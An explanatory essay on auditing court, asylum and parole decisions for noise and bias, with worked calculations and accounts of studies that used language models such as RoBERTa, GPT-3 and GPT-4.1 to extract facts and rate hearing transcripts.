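# Using language models to audit human institutional decisions for inconsistency

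## Noise, bias and what an audit of decisions measures

Courts, parole boards, benefit agencies, employers, lenders and schools all decide large numbers of similar cases and keep written records of their decisions. An audit for inconsistency compares those decisions to find out whether similar cases got similar results. Researchers have done this since at least the 1970s, mostly with questionnaires and statistics on outcomes. More recently, they have begun using language models, AI systems that read and write ordinary text, to analyze the records themselves. These transcripts, files, applications, essays and judgments run to far more pages than any reviewer has time to read.

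*They fled danger at home to make a high-stakes bet*, a Reuters article by Rosenberg, Levinson and McNeill from October 2017, describes two Honduran women with similar asylum claims who received opposite rulings. They had sat on the board of the same parent-teacher association in Tegucigalpa. Armed gang members threatened both of them in 2014, a few weeks apart, and both fled with their children to Texas and applied for asylum from the same detention centre. A judge in San Francisco let Sandra Gutierrez stay, but a judge in Charlotte, North Carolina, ordered the other woman, Ana, deported. The reporters also analysed more than 370,000 immigration cases from ten years, and found that the San Francisco judge ordered deportation in 43 percent of his cases and the Charlotte judge in 89 percent.

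Much of the vocabulary for deciding whether such a gap is an error comes from the 2021 book *Noise*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Noise is unwanted variation among decisions that ought to be the same. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, for everyone or for one group. A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes between groups or between decision-makers (the judges, commissioners, loan officers, recruiters or graders under audit), and it may or may not be an error. The 46-point gap between the two immigration judges is a disparity. Anyone who calls it noise has to show that the judges had similar cases and the same law to apply.

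### The arithmetic of error

*Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, uses target shooting to explain the difference between bias and noise. A team whose shots cluster low and to the left of the bullseye is biased. A team whose shots scatter around the bullseye is noisy, and its average may be perfect even if every shot misses. Errors in criminal sentencing can cancel out on average in the same way, but a defendant whose sentence is a year too long isn't helped by someone else's being a year too short.

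The framework puts this into two equations, which Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, set out in an editorial applying the book to radiotherapy:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Bias here is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, so both are in the units of the decision, such as months or dollars. Level noise arises because some decision-makers are harsher overall than others, and pattern noise because they differ over which cases deserve harsher treatment. In this framework, pattern noise includes occasion noise, the variation in one person's decisions on the same case at different times.

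Suppose three judges each sentence the same three defendants, in months of prison.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 16 | 30 | 18 |
| Judge B | 10 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Judge C | 18 | 32 | 40 | 30 |
| Case average | 12 | 24 | 36 | 24 |

Noise is the spread within each column. The rise from 12 to 36 months along the bottom row isn't noise, because the cases differ in seriousness. In case 1, the judges' sentences are 4 months below, 2 below and 6 above the case average, and the squares of those distances add up to 56. The squares add up to 128 in case 2 and 56 in case 3. Dividing the total of 240 by the nine sentences gives a system noise² of 26.67.

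Level noise is calculated from the right-hand column. Judge A averages 6 months below the overall figure of 24, judge B matches it and judge C is 6 above, so level noise² is (36 + 0 + 36) ÷ 3 = 24. Pattern noise is what remains after allowing for each case's seriousness and each judge's general severity. If judge A were always 6 months below the case average, the sentences would be 6, 18 and 30 months. They were actually 8, 16 and 30, which leaves differences of +2, −2 and 0. Squaring these and the differences for judges B and C, then averaging all nine squares, gives a pattern noise² of 2.67. System noise² is the sum, 24 + 2.67 = 26.67. Square roots convert the results back to months, giving a system noise of about 5.2, a level noise of 4.9 and a pattern noise of 1.6.

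Level noise is the largest source of noise in these numbers, which keeps the arithmetic simple but is probably not typical. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think pattern noise is the largest source in many systems, as the economist Arnold Kling notes in his review for Econlib.

The figure of 2.67 also has occasion noise inside it. Each judge saw each case once, so nobody can tell whether judge A's two extra months in case 1 reflect a settled view of that kind of offence or a bad morning. Separating them would take a second sentence from the same judge on the same file. (A judge who worked through all three files on one bad afternoon would push some occasion noise into the level figure too.)

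The arithmetic above did not use the correct sentences, but measuring bias requires them. If the correct sentences were 10, 22 and 34 months, the judges would be 2 months too harsh on average, bias² would be 4 and the mean squared error would be 30.67. In most institutions no one can supply the correct answers, so inconsistency is usually easier to measure than bias.

Noise and bias can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Wahid and colleagues point out that a psychological bias produces statistical bias when everyone shares it, but noise when it differs from person to person. If one judge is severe with a particular group and a colleague is equally lenient with it, the court's average for that group may look unbiased, and the judges' opposing biases show up as pattern noise.

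### Giving many people the same file

In a classic noise audit, many professionals independently judge identical files. *Noise*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a small, accidental version in which a customer sent the same application to two offices of a financial services firm, got two very different quotes and took the business to a competitor.

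The most cited deliberate audit comes from an insurance company. The median difference between its underwriters' premiums for the same risk was 55 percent of the premiums' average, which is roughly the gap between $8,000 and $14,000. When the researchers asked 828 chief executives and senior managers from various industries how much variation they expected among expert judgments, the median answer was 10 percent.

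Judges have taken part in similar exercises. Kling's review for Econlib quotes the book on a 1977 survey in which William Austin and Thomas Williams gave 47 judges the same cases. For one burglary, the recommended sentences ranged from 30 days and a $100 fine to five years in prison. In a 1981 study, described in a Sunstein interview on the University of Chicago's *Big Brains* podcast, about 200 judges read 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on a prison term in only three. Sibony and Sunstein also report a sentencing study in which the average sentence was seven years and two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years.

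Everyone in this design judges the same file, so differences in the cases cannot explain the spread. But the task is less realistic than a real case, because the judges' answers send no one to prison and a summary of a page or two leaves out the hearing. Judges may fill the gaps in different ways, in which case part of the spread comes from missing information. The design also takes a lot of professionals' time, and it does not measure the decisions an institution has already made.

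### When each case has only one decision

Historical records, by contrast, contain many real decisions, but in most institutions each case gets one decision from one person, so nearly all the cells in a table like the one above are empty. If judge A happened to draw case 3, judge B case 2 and judge C case 1, the records would show sentences of 30, 24 and 18 months, and judge A would look like the harshest of the three despite being the most lenient.

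Random assignment is the cleanest way to make judges' caseloads comparable. If a clerk assigns cases by lot, each judge's caseload will resemble the others' in the long run, even in ways that no one recorded. Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, used the random assignment of felony cases in Cook County, Illinois, to measure how much the gap in incarceration rates and sentence lengths between African American and white defendants varied from judge to judge. They compared this variation with simulations of a court in which race had no influence. The comparison matters because judges' figures also differ by chance. A judge who grants 40 percent of requests in the long run will often grant anywhere from 33 to 47 percent in a batch of 50. Because random assignment makes caseloads comparable only on average, it can show that a court is noisy but not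 which decisions were wrong.

When cases aren't assigned randomly, an auditor has to find comparable cases or adjust for the differences between them. Immigration judges in different regions have to follow the precedents of different federal appeals courts, and the immigration courts in San Francisco's appeals region rule for immigrants far more often than those in Charlotte's. After controlling for such factors, Rosenberg and colleagues still found an immigrant four times as likely to get asylum from the San Francisco judge as from the Charlotte one. That is strong evidence of inconsistency, but it depends on whether the controls cover the relevant differences between cases. Whether the immigrant has a lawyer is an obvious factor to control for. The news site Mission Local reported that 81 percent of the asylum seekers before one Sacramento judge had an attorney, compared with 97 percent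 in the San Francisco cases it compared them with.

The remaining option is a second reading, in which another person, or now a model, judges the old file afresh.

### The parole rulings before and after meals

The best-known claim to have found occasion noise in real decisions comes from Israel, and the dispute over it centers on the order of the cases.

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, collected 1,112 rulings that eight parole judges made over 50 days. The judges stopped twice a day to eat, which divided the day into three sessions. About 65 percent of rulings favoured the prisoner at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65 percent after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that mentally tired judges fall back on the easier answer of refusing. They controlled for the gravity of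 the offence, previous imprisonment, time served and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. They also argued that the order of cases was effectively arbitrary. Judges called breaks without knowing which case came next, they said, and a case's place in the queue depended, with rare exceptions, on when the prisoner's attorney arrived.

For *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* (2011), Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed lawyers, a parole judge, and prison and court staff. They learned that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before stopping, and that within a session prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners made up about a third of cases and won parole 15 percent of the time, against 35 percent for prisoners with a lawyer. This order would make the grant rate fall during a session even if the judges never tired. On those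 figures, though, the rate would fall only from 35 percent to 15, a much smaller drop than in Danziger and colleagues' data. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted after they controlled for legal representation.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, noted that the reply did not report whether the effect kept its size, and simulated another mechanism. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones. The simulation assumed a perfectly consistent judge who avoids starting a case that looks too long for the time left before lunch. With five minutes left, 12 percent of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46 percent of the unfavourable ones. Since 36 percent of all cases were favourable, only about one in eight of the cases that fit would be decided in the prisoner's favour. The longer cases, which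 are more often favourable, move to the start of the next session and raise the rate of favourable rulings there. The simulated curve looked much like the real one.

This explanation assumes that judges have some idea of how long the next case will take, but the original authors say the judges had no details in advance. When Glöckner removed this assumption, the effect disappeared. It returned when he allowed for a slight correlation between successive rulings and dropped the last 5 percent of cases in each session, which the 2011 graph had also left out.

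*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, uses new data from the same setting. It analysed 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008 and found a fall from about 60 percent to around 30. Of the twelve characteristics checked, only having a lawyer varied with a prisoner's place in the queue, becoming less common later on. The decline remained after accounting for lawyers, and there was little sign that judges' planning of session length was the main cause. The paper also reports officials as saying that the prison service set the order at random, which seems inconsistent with the 2011 account of attorneys' arrival times.

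On this evidence, the order of cases seems likely to have some effect, perhaps half as large as the famous estimate. How much of it is due to fatigue remains unclear. An auditor with only outcomes and clock times would have found a very large inconsistency but could not have seen how the queue contributed to it. Anyone auditing records therefore needs to learn how cases reach the decision-maker before measuring anything.

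### Variation that an institution may want

Many decision-makers would object to auditing their decisions for inconsistency. Dana Marks, then president of the National Association of Immigration Judges, told Rosenberg and colleagues that each case is like "a 1,000 piece puzzle", and that two cases that look identical on the surface can properly have different outcomes.

American judges made the same complaint about the federal sentencing guidelines that followed the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which were mandatory and narrowed the differences between judges. Sunstein says in the University of Chicago interview that many judges hated the guidelines because judges had the offender in front of them and the people who wrote the rules did not. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. According to one study cited in the programme, harsh judges had been giving sentences almost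 three months longer than their colleagues, and that gap doubled after the change. The sentencing gap between Black and white defendants convicted of the same crime also grew.

Making decisions uniform can also make them less accurate. In the example of the three judges, where the right sentences are 10, 22 and 34 months, the court could remove its noise by making everyone sentence like judge C. But every judge would then make judge C's errors, and the mean squared error would rise from 30.67 to 66.67. Kling raises a different worry in his Econlib review, that tight rules may put off the open-minded people whom an institution most wants making its judgments.

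Variation is legitimate where a decision-maker responds to something in the case that the law or the institution's policy allows them to weigh, or where the institution has deliberately left a choice open and would accept either answer. It is hard to defend when it comes from who handled the case or the time of day. Much pattern noise falls between these because, as Sibony and Sunstein say, it reflects the values and tastes of individuals. One judge may be more lenient with repeat offenders than another on principle, but a defendant's sentence still depends on which judge hears the case. Statistics can't settle whether that is acceptable, so the institution has to say which factors may count, preferably before the audit begins. Even Sibony and Sunstein accept that eliminating all noise may not be worth the effort.

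### What reading the text adds

To apply any such standard, an auditor has to know the facts of the case. The Reuters analysis of 370,000 cases used a government database, but the two women's files held much more information. Gutierrez's lawyers argued that she was at risk for her political opinion, as a member of a group of Hondurans opposed to gangs in schools, and as the relative of someone under threat. Ana's lawyer relied on political opinion alone. The Charlotte judge wrote that Ana had trouble naming the other board members, and that in an early interview she had spoken of gangs wanting her money and never mentioned the association. Some readers will decide that the two cases were different after all, and others will think that the San Francisco judge would have forgiven the lapses, but both judgments depend on facts recorded in prose.

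Researchers have long been able to extract such facts by reading a modest number of records. *Racial Disparities in Lifer Parole Outcomes* (2021) uses a little over 700 transcripts of California parole hearings for people serving life sentences, and reports that Black candidates were less likely than white ones to win release. Meier and colleagues had no records of what people said at the Israeli hearings, where mitigating circumstances may have come up. A language model can read many times more text than a research team. An auditing model is one that reads the records to extract facts, score cases or pick out decisions for review. It could go through every asylum opinion in an archive and note which grounds the lawyer argued and whether the judge doubted the applicant's word. The auditor would use the same equations but could match cases on far more of what mattered to the decision.

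It can do so only where someone wrote down the reasons. Ana's judge explained his in a written opinion, but Gutierrez received a one-page form with an X in the box next to "granted".

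## Turning court and parole records into data

California parole hearings leave a much fuller record than a checked box on a form. When a person serving a life sentence becomes eligible for release, two commissioners question them, generally for more than an hour, while a court reporter takes down every word. The average transcript is 150 pages long. The transcripts are public, but the parole board releases very little tabular data about its cases.

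Hong (2023), in *Project Recon*, a doctoral dissertation at Stanford University, analysed 35,105 of these hearings from 2007 to 2019, about five million pages. It is a detailed example of an extraction audit. The auditor chooses the facts that ought to matter to a decision, has people label those facts in a sample of records, uses a model to extract them from every record, and checks the model's accuracy one fact at a time. The last step is to test whether the decision-maker's identity or the person's race still predicts the outcome among cases with similar facts. (The project also proposed using the extracted facts to pick out individual refusals for reconsideration.)

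### Choosing and labelling the facts

California law narrows the choice of facts. Since 2008 the parole board has had to decide whether the person currently poses an unreasonable risk to public safety, and it cannot refuse parole solely because of the gravity of the original crime. Conduct in prison, rehabilitation programmes and plans for life after release are therefore relevant, unlike the commissioner's name. The project team consulted legal experts, former parole candidates, advocacy groups, the governor's office and the board itself, and drew up a list of 118 possible facts.

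Ten paid research assistants trained for three weeks on the same three transcripts before labelling others. Their software required them to click on the sentences that supported each answer, and each transcript took about 40 minutes. The team dropped facts that the assistants could not record consistently, that hardly varied between hearings or that appeared in too few transcripts. The dropped facts included childhood neglect, homelessness before the crime and whether the person had somewhere to live on release, all of which a commissioner might reasonably consider. The hand-labelled set that Hong analysed covers 688 hearings.

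Even trained readers disagreed about facts that sound simple. Pairs of readers always agreed on whether the offence was sexual, but they agreed only 64 percent of the time on whether the candidate had a job offer, and only 44 percent of the time on participation in educational programmes. In one transcript, a candidate facing deportation told the commissioners that he had a couple of offers in the other country, but would have to check with a centre there that might train him for a job. Careful readers could disagree about whether that is a job offer, so a model can't settle the question until the auditor has decided what counts as one.

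### Getting the facts out of the transcripts

Many of the facts could be collected without a language model. The title page of each transcript gave the date, the prison, the commissioners' names and whether a prosecutor or a victim attended, and the closing page gave the decision. After a lawsuit, the corrections department supplied each candidate's race and whether they had hired a private lawyer. Software had to find the rest in about 20,000 words of conversation, at a time when most language models could process only 500 to 1,000 words at once.

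Hong combined many small rules to extract facts that people state in predictable words. One rule might check whether the phrase "first degree" appears in the first ten turns of the conversation. A statistical model then learned from the hand-labelled transcripts how much weight to give each rule.

Hong measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. Suppose 100 transcripts contain a job offer, and a model reports an offer in 90 transcripts and is right about 80. It made 10 false alarms and missed 20 offers, so its F1 is 2 × 80 ÷ (90 + 100), or 0.84. The weighted rules reached 0.87 on whether a candidate had attended a gang programme, but only 0.41 on education level.

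Hong extracted the harder facts in two steps. Hand-written rules first searched each transcript for likely passages, such as the text around "115", the number of the prison's disciplinary form. A RoBERTa-family language model then extracted the fact from those passages alone. The model had 128 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and was trained for each fact on roughly 560 to 1,170 labelled transcripts. For education level, this method raised the F1 from 0.41 to 0.84. The table gives scores for three other facts, alongside those of the human readers.

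| Fact | Pairs of readers agreeing | Readers' F1 | Best earlier method's F1 | Final method's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer on release | 64% | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Year of last disciplinary write-up | 72% | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Psychologist's risk rating | 74% | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The final method was about as accurate as the people, although the write-up score is based on only 48 test transcripts. For the risk rating, a second set of rules did slightly better than the language model. Psychologists use several other tests that also give results of low, moderate or high, and Hong suspected that these led the model to make errors.

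A single accuracy score does not show which cases a model gets wrong. In one experiment with the risk rating, the model's answers correlated with how often "gang" or "murder" appeared in the passage. Hong did not use that version. If an auditor did, a variable meant to record the psychologist's opinion would partly record the offence. Random mistakes usually make a real association look weaker, but mistakes that correlate with the offence or the candidate's race can create a false one. Auditors therefore need to check accuracy within groups of cases as well as overall.

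Current models can read a whole transcript at once, so an auditor starting today could probably skip the search for passages. The labelling would still take as long, because someone has to decide what counts as a job offer and measure how often the model identifies one correctly.

### What predicted release

Once the facts were in a table, Hong fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each fact changes the odds of parole when the other facts stay the same. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds double, so a person with a 20 percent chance of parole (odds of 1 to 4) would instead have a 33 percent chance (odds of 1 to 2). Twenty percent is realistic, since the board granted parole in 1,181 of its 6,061 hearings in 2019.

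To find out what the extraction had added, Hong compared three regressions by their AUC, the probability that a regression ranks a random successful hearing above a random unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A regression on 34,993 hearings that used mainly official data scored 0.730. Adding the extracted facts raised this to 0.822, though part of the gain came from the attendance of victims and prosecutors, which can be read from the title page. A regression on the 688 hand-labelled hearings, with more facts about each case, scored 0.804.

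The small hand-labelled sample explained decisions nearly as well as the full set, but its estimates were less precise. The odds ratio for having a private lawyer was 1.71 in the sample, with too few hearings to rule out chance by the usual standard. In the full set it was 2.11, and chance was a very unlikely explanation.

The psychologist's risk rating was the strongest predictor among the facts of the case. Each step up its five-level scale roughly halved the odds of parole, and a candidate with a high rating had odds about 19 times lower than a similar candidate with a low one. A year without a disciplinary write-up raised the odds by only 2 percent, but the rating may already reflect write-ups, since psychologists know about them. A confirmed job offer raised the odds by 38 percent. If a victim or a victim's representative attended, the odds fell by more than half.

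The outcome also depended on the presiding commissioner. For each hearing, Hong calculated that commissioner's grant rate from earlier hearings only, so that the decision under study could not affect it. The rate was 4.8 percent for a commissioner at the 10th percentile and 34.4 percent for one at the 90th. Some of that gap arises because grants became more common over the years and commissioners at high-security prisons see different candidates. After controlling for the year, the type of prison and the extracted facts, Hong still found that the odds of parole were 2.8 times as high with the more lenient of these two commissioners as with the harsher one. A candidate with a 20 percent chance before the harsher commissioner would have about a 41 percent chance before the more lenient one.

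The role of race was less clear, because the estimates depended on which other variables were in the regression. The table gives the odds of parole relative to those of white candidates, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences (p < 0.05).

| Regression | Black candidates | Latinx candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly official data | 0.95 | 1.14* |
| With the extracted facts | 0.95 | 0.91* |
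| With the extracted facts, hearings from 2014 on | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| With the extracted facts and only the unexplained part of the risk rating | 0.84* | 0.89* |

Latinx candidates appear to have an advantage in the official data and a small disadvantage once the extracted facts come in, and the disadvantage nearly disappears if the analysis starts in 2014. That is weak evidence either way. (The dissertation's discussion puts the Latinx figure at 0.55, but its regression table has 0.91. The 0.55 matches a different table, on who hires a private lawyer.)

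The last row needs more explanation. Black candidates tended to get worse risk ratings than white candidates with the same extracted facts. An ordinary regression compares Black and white candidates with the same rating, so it leaves out any disadvantage that came through the rating. Hong therefore predicted each rating from race and the facts the psychologist would have known, and used only the difference between the actual and predicted ratings in the parole regression. Any racial gap in the ratings then counted towards the estimate for race, and the odds ratio for Black candidates fell from 0.95 to 0.84.

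The right figure depends on whether the gap in ratings reflects a real difference in risk, which the transcripts can't show. The same problem arises with private lawyers, who represented white candidates in 27 percent of their hearings and Black candidates in 18 percent. A regression that holds the type of lawyer constant leaves the effect of that difference out of its estimate.

### Testing commissioners against chance

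A regression can control only for facts that someone has extracted. Hong's other test of the commissioners needed only the prison, the year, the commissioner's name and the result, all taken from the title and closing pages. The test assumes that within one prison and one year, hearings are assigned to commissioners more or less at random. Hong then calculated how much the commissioners' grant rates would differ by chance.

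Suppose a prison holds ten parole hearings in a year. Commissioner X presides over five and grants parole in four, while Commissioner Y presides over the other five and grants none. We can test how surprising this is by keeping the ten results fixed and randomly reassigning five hearings to each commissioner. There are 252 possible sets of five hearings for X.

| Grants among X's five hearings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
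|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible sets | 6 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 6 |
| Share of all sets | 2.4% | 23.8% | 47.6% | 23.8% | 2.4% |

X would get all four grants by luck 2.4 percent of the time. Among 52 commissioners with similar caseloads, about one would do so by luck, even though the result may look suspicious for a single commissioner. Luck is easier to rule out with larger caseloads. If X granted parole in 30 of 50 hearings and Y in 10 of 50, fewer than one random deal in 20,000 would give X as many grants.

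Hong randomly reassigned the real hearings among commissioners 10,000 times, keeping each commissioner's number of hearings at every prison in every year. The test covered the 52 commissioners who had presided over at least 50 hearings. Because some of the 52 could look unusual by chance, Hong counted only commissioners whose real grant rate fell outside the middle 99.9 percent of their random results. Hong found 14 such commissioners; if luck were the only cause, the probability of finding even one would be about 5 percent.

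This is strong evidence of level noise if the assumption about assignment holds. Hong argues that a candidate with a hearing in June could just as easily have had one in May, before whichever commissioner was at the prison that month. That is plausible, but a commissioner who regularly took a particular type of case, such as the special hearings for people who offended when young, could look lenient or harsh only because of the cases they heard.

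The result doesn't show that the other 38 commissioners decide alike. Some had too few hearings for a moderate difference to be distinguished from chance, and where one commissioner heard every case at a prison in a given year, the test had no other commissioner to swap in. The test also can't detect pattern noise. Two commissioners who each release a fifth of their candidates would both pass, even if they would have chosen entirely different people.

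### Judges and cities in Canada's Federal Court

In some courts, researchers have to extract even the judge's name and the result from free text. People facing deportation from Canada can ask the Federal Court for a stay of removal, an order that puts the deportation on hold. The court lists the events in each case in an online docket. In *Luck of the Draw III*, Rehaag (2024) used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, to extract data on thousands of stay applications from these dockets.

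The Refugee Law Lab's *Luck of the Draw III* dataset contains the court's online immigration dockets for cases filed from 1997 to 2022, written in English, French, or a mix of both. Slaw's *Using AI for Legal Research*, a January 2023 article by an immigration lawyer, describes how Rehaag processed ten years of these dockets. He fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on docket entries paired with the right answers. In one task, the right answer was the judge's surname, or "none" if the entry mentioned only "the presiding judge". He then used further rules to combine the answers for separate entries into a result for each case, and verified the data before running any statistics.

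A person can check a surname against a docket entry in seconds, so this kind of extraction is much easier to verify than a judgment about someone's job prospects. But the Refugee Law Lab, which Rehaag directs, calls the data preliminary and warns that it may contain inaccuracies. Errors could matter because lawyers use Rehaag's statistics to argue that particular judges are biased. The lawyer writing for Slaw once used Rehaag's research to get a judge to step aside from a case.

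Rehaag found that the share of stay applications granted varied widely from judge to judge, and argued that the court should encourage more consistency. Rates also differed by city, with judges granting 16.2 percent of applications in Winnipeg and 38.9 percent in Toronto from 2012 to 2022.

The lawyer had practised in both cities and was not surprised. Most people ask a border officer to postpone the deportation before they go to court, and in the lawyer's experience Winnipeg's officers were more sympathetic than Toronto's, so the strongest Winnipeg cases never reached a judge. Suppose each city has 100 people facing deportation, 40 of them with strong cases. If Winnipeg's officers postpone 30 of the strong cases, the judges there see 70 applications, 10 of them strong. If Toronto's officers postpone none, the judges there see all 100, 40 of them strong. Judges who applied the same standard,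 granting every strong case and no others, would have grant rates of 14 percent in Winnipeg and 40 percent in Toronto.

This is one lawyer's experience, but it could account for a large part of the gap. It would not explain differences between judges who sit in the same city and see the same officers' refusals. Running Hong's chance test within each city and year would be a good way to measure those differences, provided the court does not steer particular cases to particular judges. The dockets contain too little about the merits of each application to support much more analysis than that.

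### Rating what parole candidates say

Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues (2026), in *On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings*, tried to measure the merits of each case by having a model rate what the candidate said. They obtained 1,659 audio recordings of hearings, from Nevada in 2017 and Kentucky in 2021. Only these two states would supply large numbers of recordings for free, so the sample doesn't represent the country. Software transcribed the recordings, and two research assistants corrected the transcripts. The boards granted parole in 52 percent of the cases.

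The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 everything a candidate said in the hearing. It used ten-point scales to rate how far the candidate expressed remorse, asked for forgiveness, used evasive language or distanced themselves from the crime. It also rated self-serving regret, meaning sorrow about what the candidate had lost by going to prison, and the coherence, fluency and grammar of the speech. For remorse, the researchers instructed it to write a summary first and base the rating on that.

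Five research assistants then read 40 transcripts, half of which GPT-4.1 had rated high on remorse and half low. A majority agreed with the model on 39 of the 40. For evasiveness, a majority agreed on 34 of 38. These are good results, but they test only whether the model can tell high from low. The regressions used the full ten-point scale, and nobody checked whether transcripts rated 6 show more remorse than those rated 5.

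Büschken and colleagues first predicted the boards' decisions from the candidate's race, sex, age, offence, state and official risk assessment. They then added the length of the hearing, the number of questions and the language ratings. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of parole associated with each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Before adding language | After |
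|---|---|---|
| Black | −7.4 | −4.5 |
| Hispanic | −6.3 | +0.3 |
| Sexual offence | −25.0 | −19.5 |
| Female | +18.1 | +14.3 |

After the change, neither the Black nor the Hispanic figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The Hispanic figure provides almost no information about Kentucky, where the sample included only four Hispanic candidates. Each extra point of remorse was associated with a 3.7-point rise in the probability of parole, and each extra point of coherence with a 4.7-point rise. The remorse figure is pooled across states that differed greatly, since an extra point multiplied the odds of parole by about 2.6 in Kentucky and 1.25 in Nevada.

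The figures for race and offence shrank because a regression divides the explanation among the variables it contains. If Black candidates received lower ratings for remorse or coherence on average, the first regression would attribute the effect to race and the second would attribute most of it to language. Likewise, if people convicted of sexual offences spoke more evasively, the second regression would attribute part of the penalty for the offence to evasiveness. Adding the language ratings did not change the difference in how often each group won parole.

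### When a control carries bias

An auditor can conclude that the boards were responding to remorse, and that race mattered less than it seemed, only if the ratings were equally accurate for every group. Suppose that Black and white candidates are equally remorseful, that a board's prejudice lowers Black candidates' chances by 7.4 percentage points, and that the auditing model rates Black candidates' remorse one point too low. A Black candidate rated 5 should have been rated 6, but the regression compares him with white candidates who were correctly rated 5. His extra point of remorse raises his chances by 3.7 percentage points, so the auditor would report a gap of 3.7 percentage points, half the true effect of the prejudice.

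There is no evidence that GPT-4.1 made this error in the Nevada and Kentucky hearings, but the high-or-low check was not designed to find it. Büschken and colleagues acknowledge that their coherence rating may also pick up education, class, and racial and gender differences in how people communicate. The same warning seems to apply to remorse, though they don't say so, because the model can judge remorse only from the way the candidate speaks. The researchers treated self-serving regret as a sign that a candidate had not changed, yet each extra point on that rating went with a 3-percentage-point rise in the probability of parole. The boards may have sympathized with such regret, or the rating may have measured something else.

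An accurate rating could still conceal unfairness, because what candidates say depends partly on how commissioners treat them. A study by Siskou and Espinoza, cited by Büschken and colleagues, found that the share of yes-or-no questions from California's commissioners varied with the candidate's race and gender. Candidates who get mostly yes-or-no questions have less opportunity to express remorse. In Hong's transcripts, Latinx candidates spoke about 1,000 fewer words on average than white candidates. If commissioners elicit less from some groups and then deny them parole for showing too little remorse, controlling for remorse hides part of the unfairness the audit is meant to detect.

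People also disagree about what remorse is. An earlier study of 754 California hearings had human coders mark whether each candidate had expressed remorse, and found no significant effect on decisions. Büschken and colleagues used a ten-point scale in two other states and found a clear effect. The boards may differ, or a yes-or-no label may be too crude, since nearly anyone can say they are sorry.

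Commissioners seem to mean something more demanding by "remorse." Young and Chimowitz, whose research Büschken and colleagues drew on for their ratings, found that California's board looked for candidates who traced the crime to a deficiency in themselves and could describe the state's part in changing them. A person who deeply regrets a death but blames poverty or addiction might score high on an everyday definition of remorse and low on the board's.

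An auditor must choose one of these definitions before writing the model's instructions. The board's own definition will probably predict its decisions better, but it builds the board's view of a good candidate into the control. If that view disadvantages some groups, the disadvantage will appear in the regression as a legitimate reason for refusal. Reporting the racial gap with and without the disputed control, as Büschken and colleagues did, at least shows readers how much the result depends on the choice.

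## Comparing each decision with similar cases

Racial gaps and harsh commissioners can be detected only by comparing many hearings. Someone denied parole needs to know whether their own hearing went wrong, but in California often nobody checks. The governor's office reviews every decision to grant parole but only a small fraction of denials, and people who are denied wait three to fifteen years for their next hearing.

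*The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to find parole refusals that deserve a second look. The first step, reconnaissance, is to find patterns across all the decisions, with the kind of extraction and regression that Hong later carried out. The second, reconsideration, is to flag individual decisions that depart from those patterns so that a person can review them. Suppose the board grants parole to 90 percent of candidates who have served over 25 years, completed more than 15 programmes and had no disciplinary write-ups in the last five years. The tool would flag the refusals of the other 10 percent. Some of those refusals may be sound, since the commissioner may have had a good reason that isn't among the three facts. A refusal becomes final only after 120 days, which leaves time for the review.

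### Choosing what counts as similar

The simplest way to find cases comparable to a decision is to find its nearest neighbours. An auditor turns the facts of each case into numbers, weights them, calculates the distance between cases and checks the outcomes of the closest ones. Bell and colleagues built a prototype from 426 hand-labelled hearings of people who had committed their crimes when young. The user describes an imaginary candidate, and the screen shows the most similar real candidates around them, coloured by outcome. The prototype was for exploring the data, and they had not yet built the version that would flag real cases. Errors in extracting the facts would place candidates among the wrong neighbours.

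An auditor can skip the extraction by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces from a text. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, so the auditor can compare two files by calculating the distance between their embeddings. But files with similar wording can still differ legally. *Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-defence, which can make two assaults with nearly identical descriptions very different cases.

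Choosing among extracted facts is difficult too. Bell and colleagues fitted two decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to the same parole hearings. One tree first splits the candidates by whether the psychologist rated them a low risk, and the other by whether they had a write-up in the last five years. The trees predict decisions about equally well, but they group the candidates differently.

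The effect on flags can be large. Suppose a board has decided 200 cases, and the table shows how many candidates in each group won parole.

| | No recent write-up | Recent write-up |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 95 of 100 | 4 of 10 |
| Higher risk | 4 of 10 | 5 of 80 |

The auditor flags a refusal if at least 90 percent of similar candidates won parole. If "similar" means having the same risk rating, 99 of the 110 low-risk candidates won parole and the auditor flags the other 11. If it means having the same write-up record, 99 of the 110 candidates without a recent write-up won parole, and the auditor again flags the other 11. Only five candidates are flagged under both definitions. The other six flagged by risk rating had a recent write-up, and the other six flagged by write-up record had a higher risk rating.

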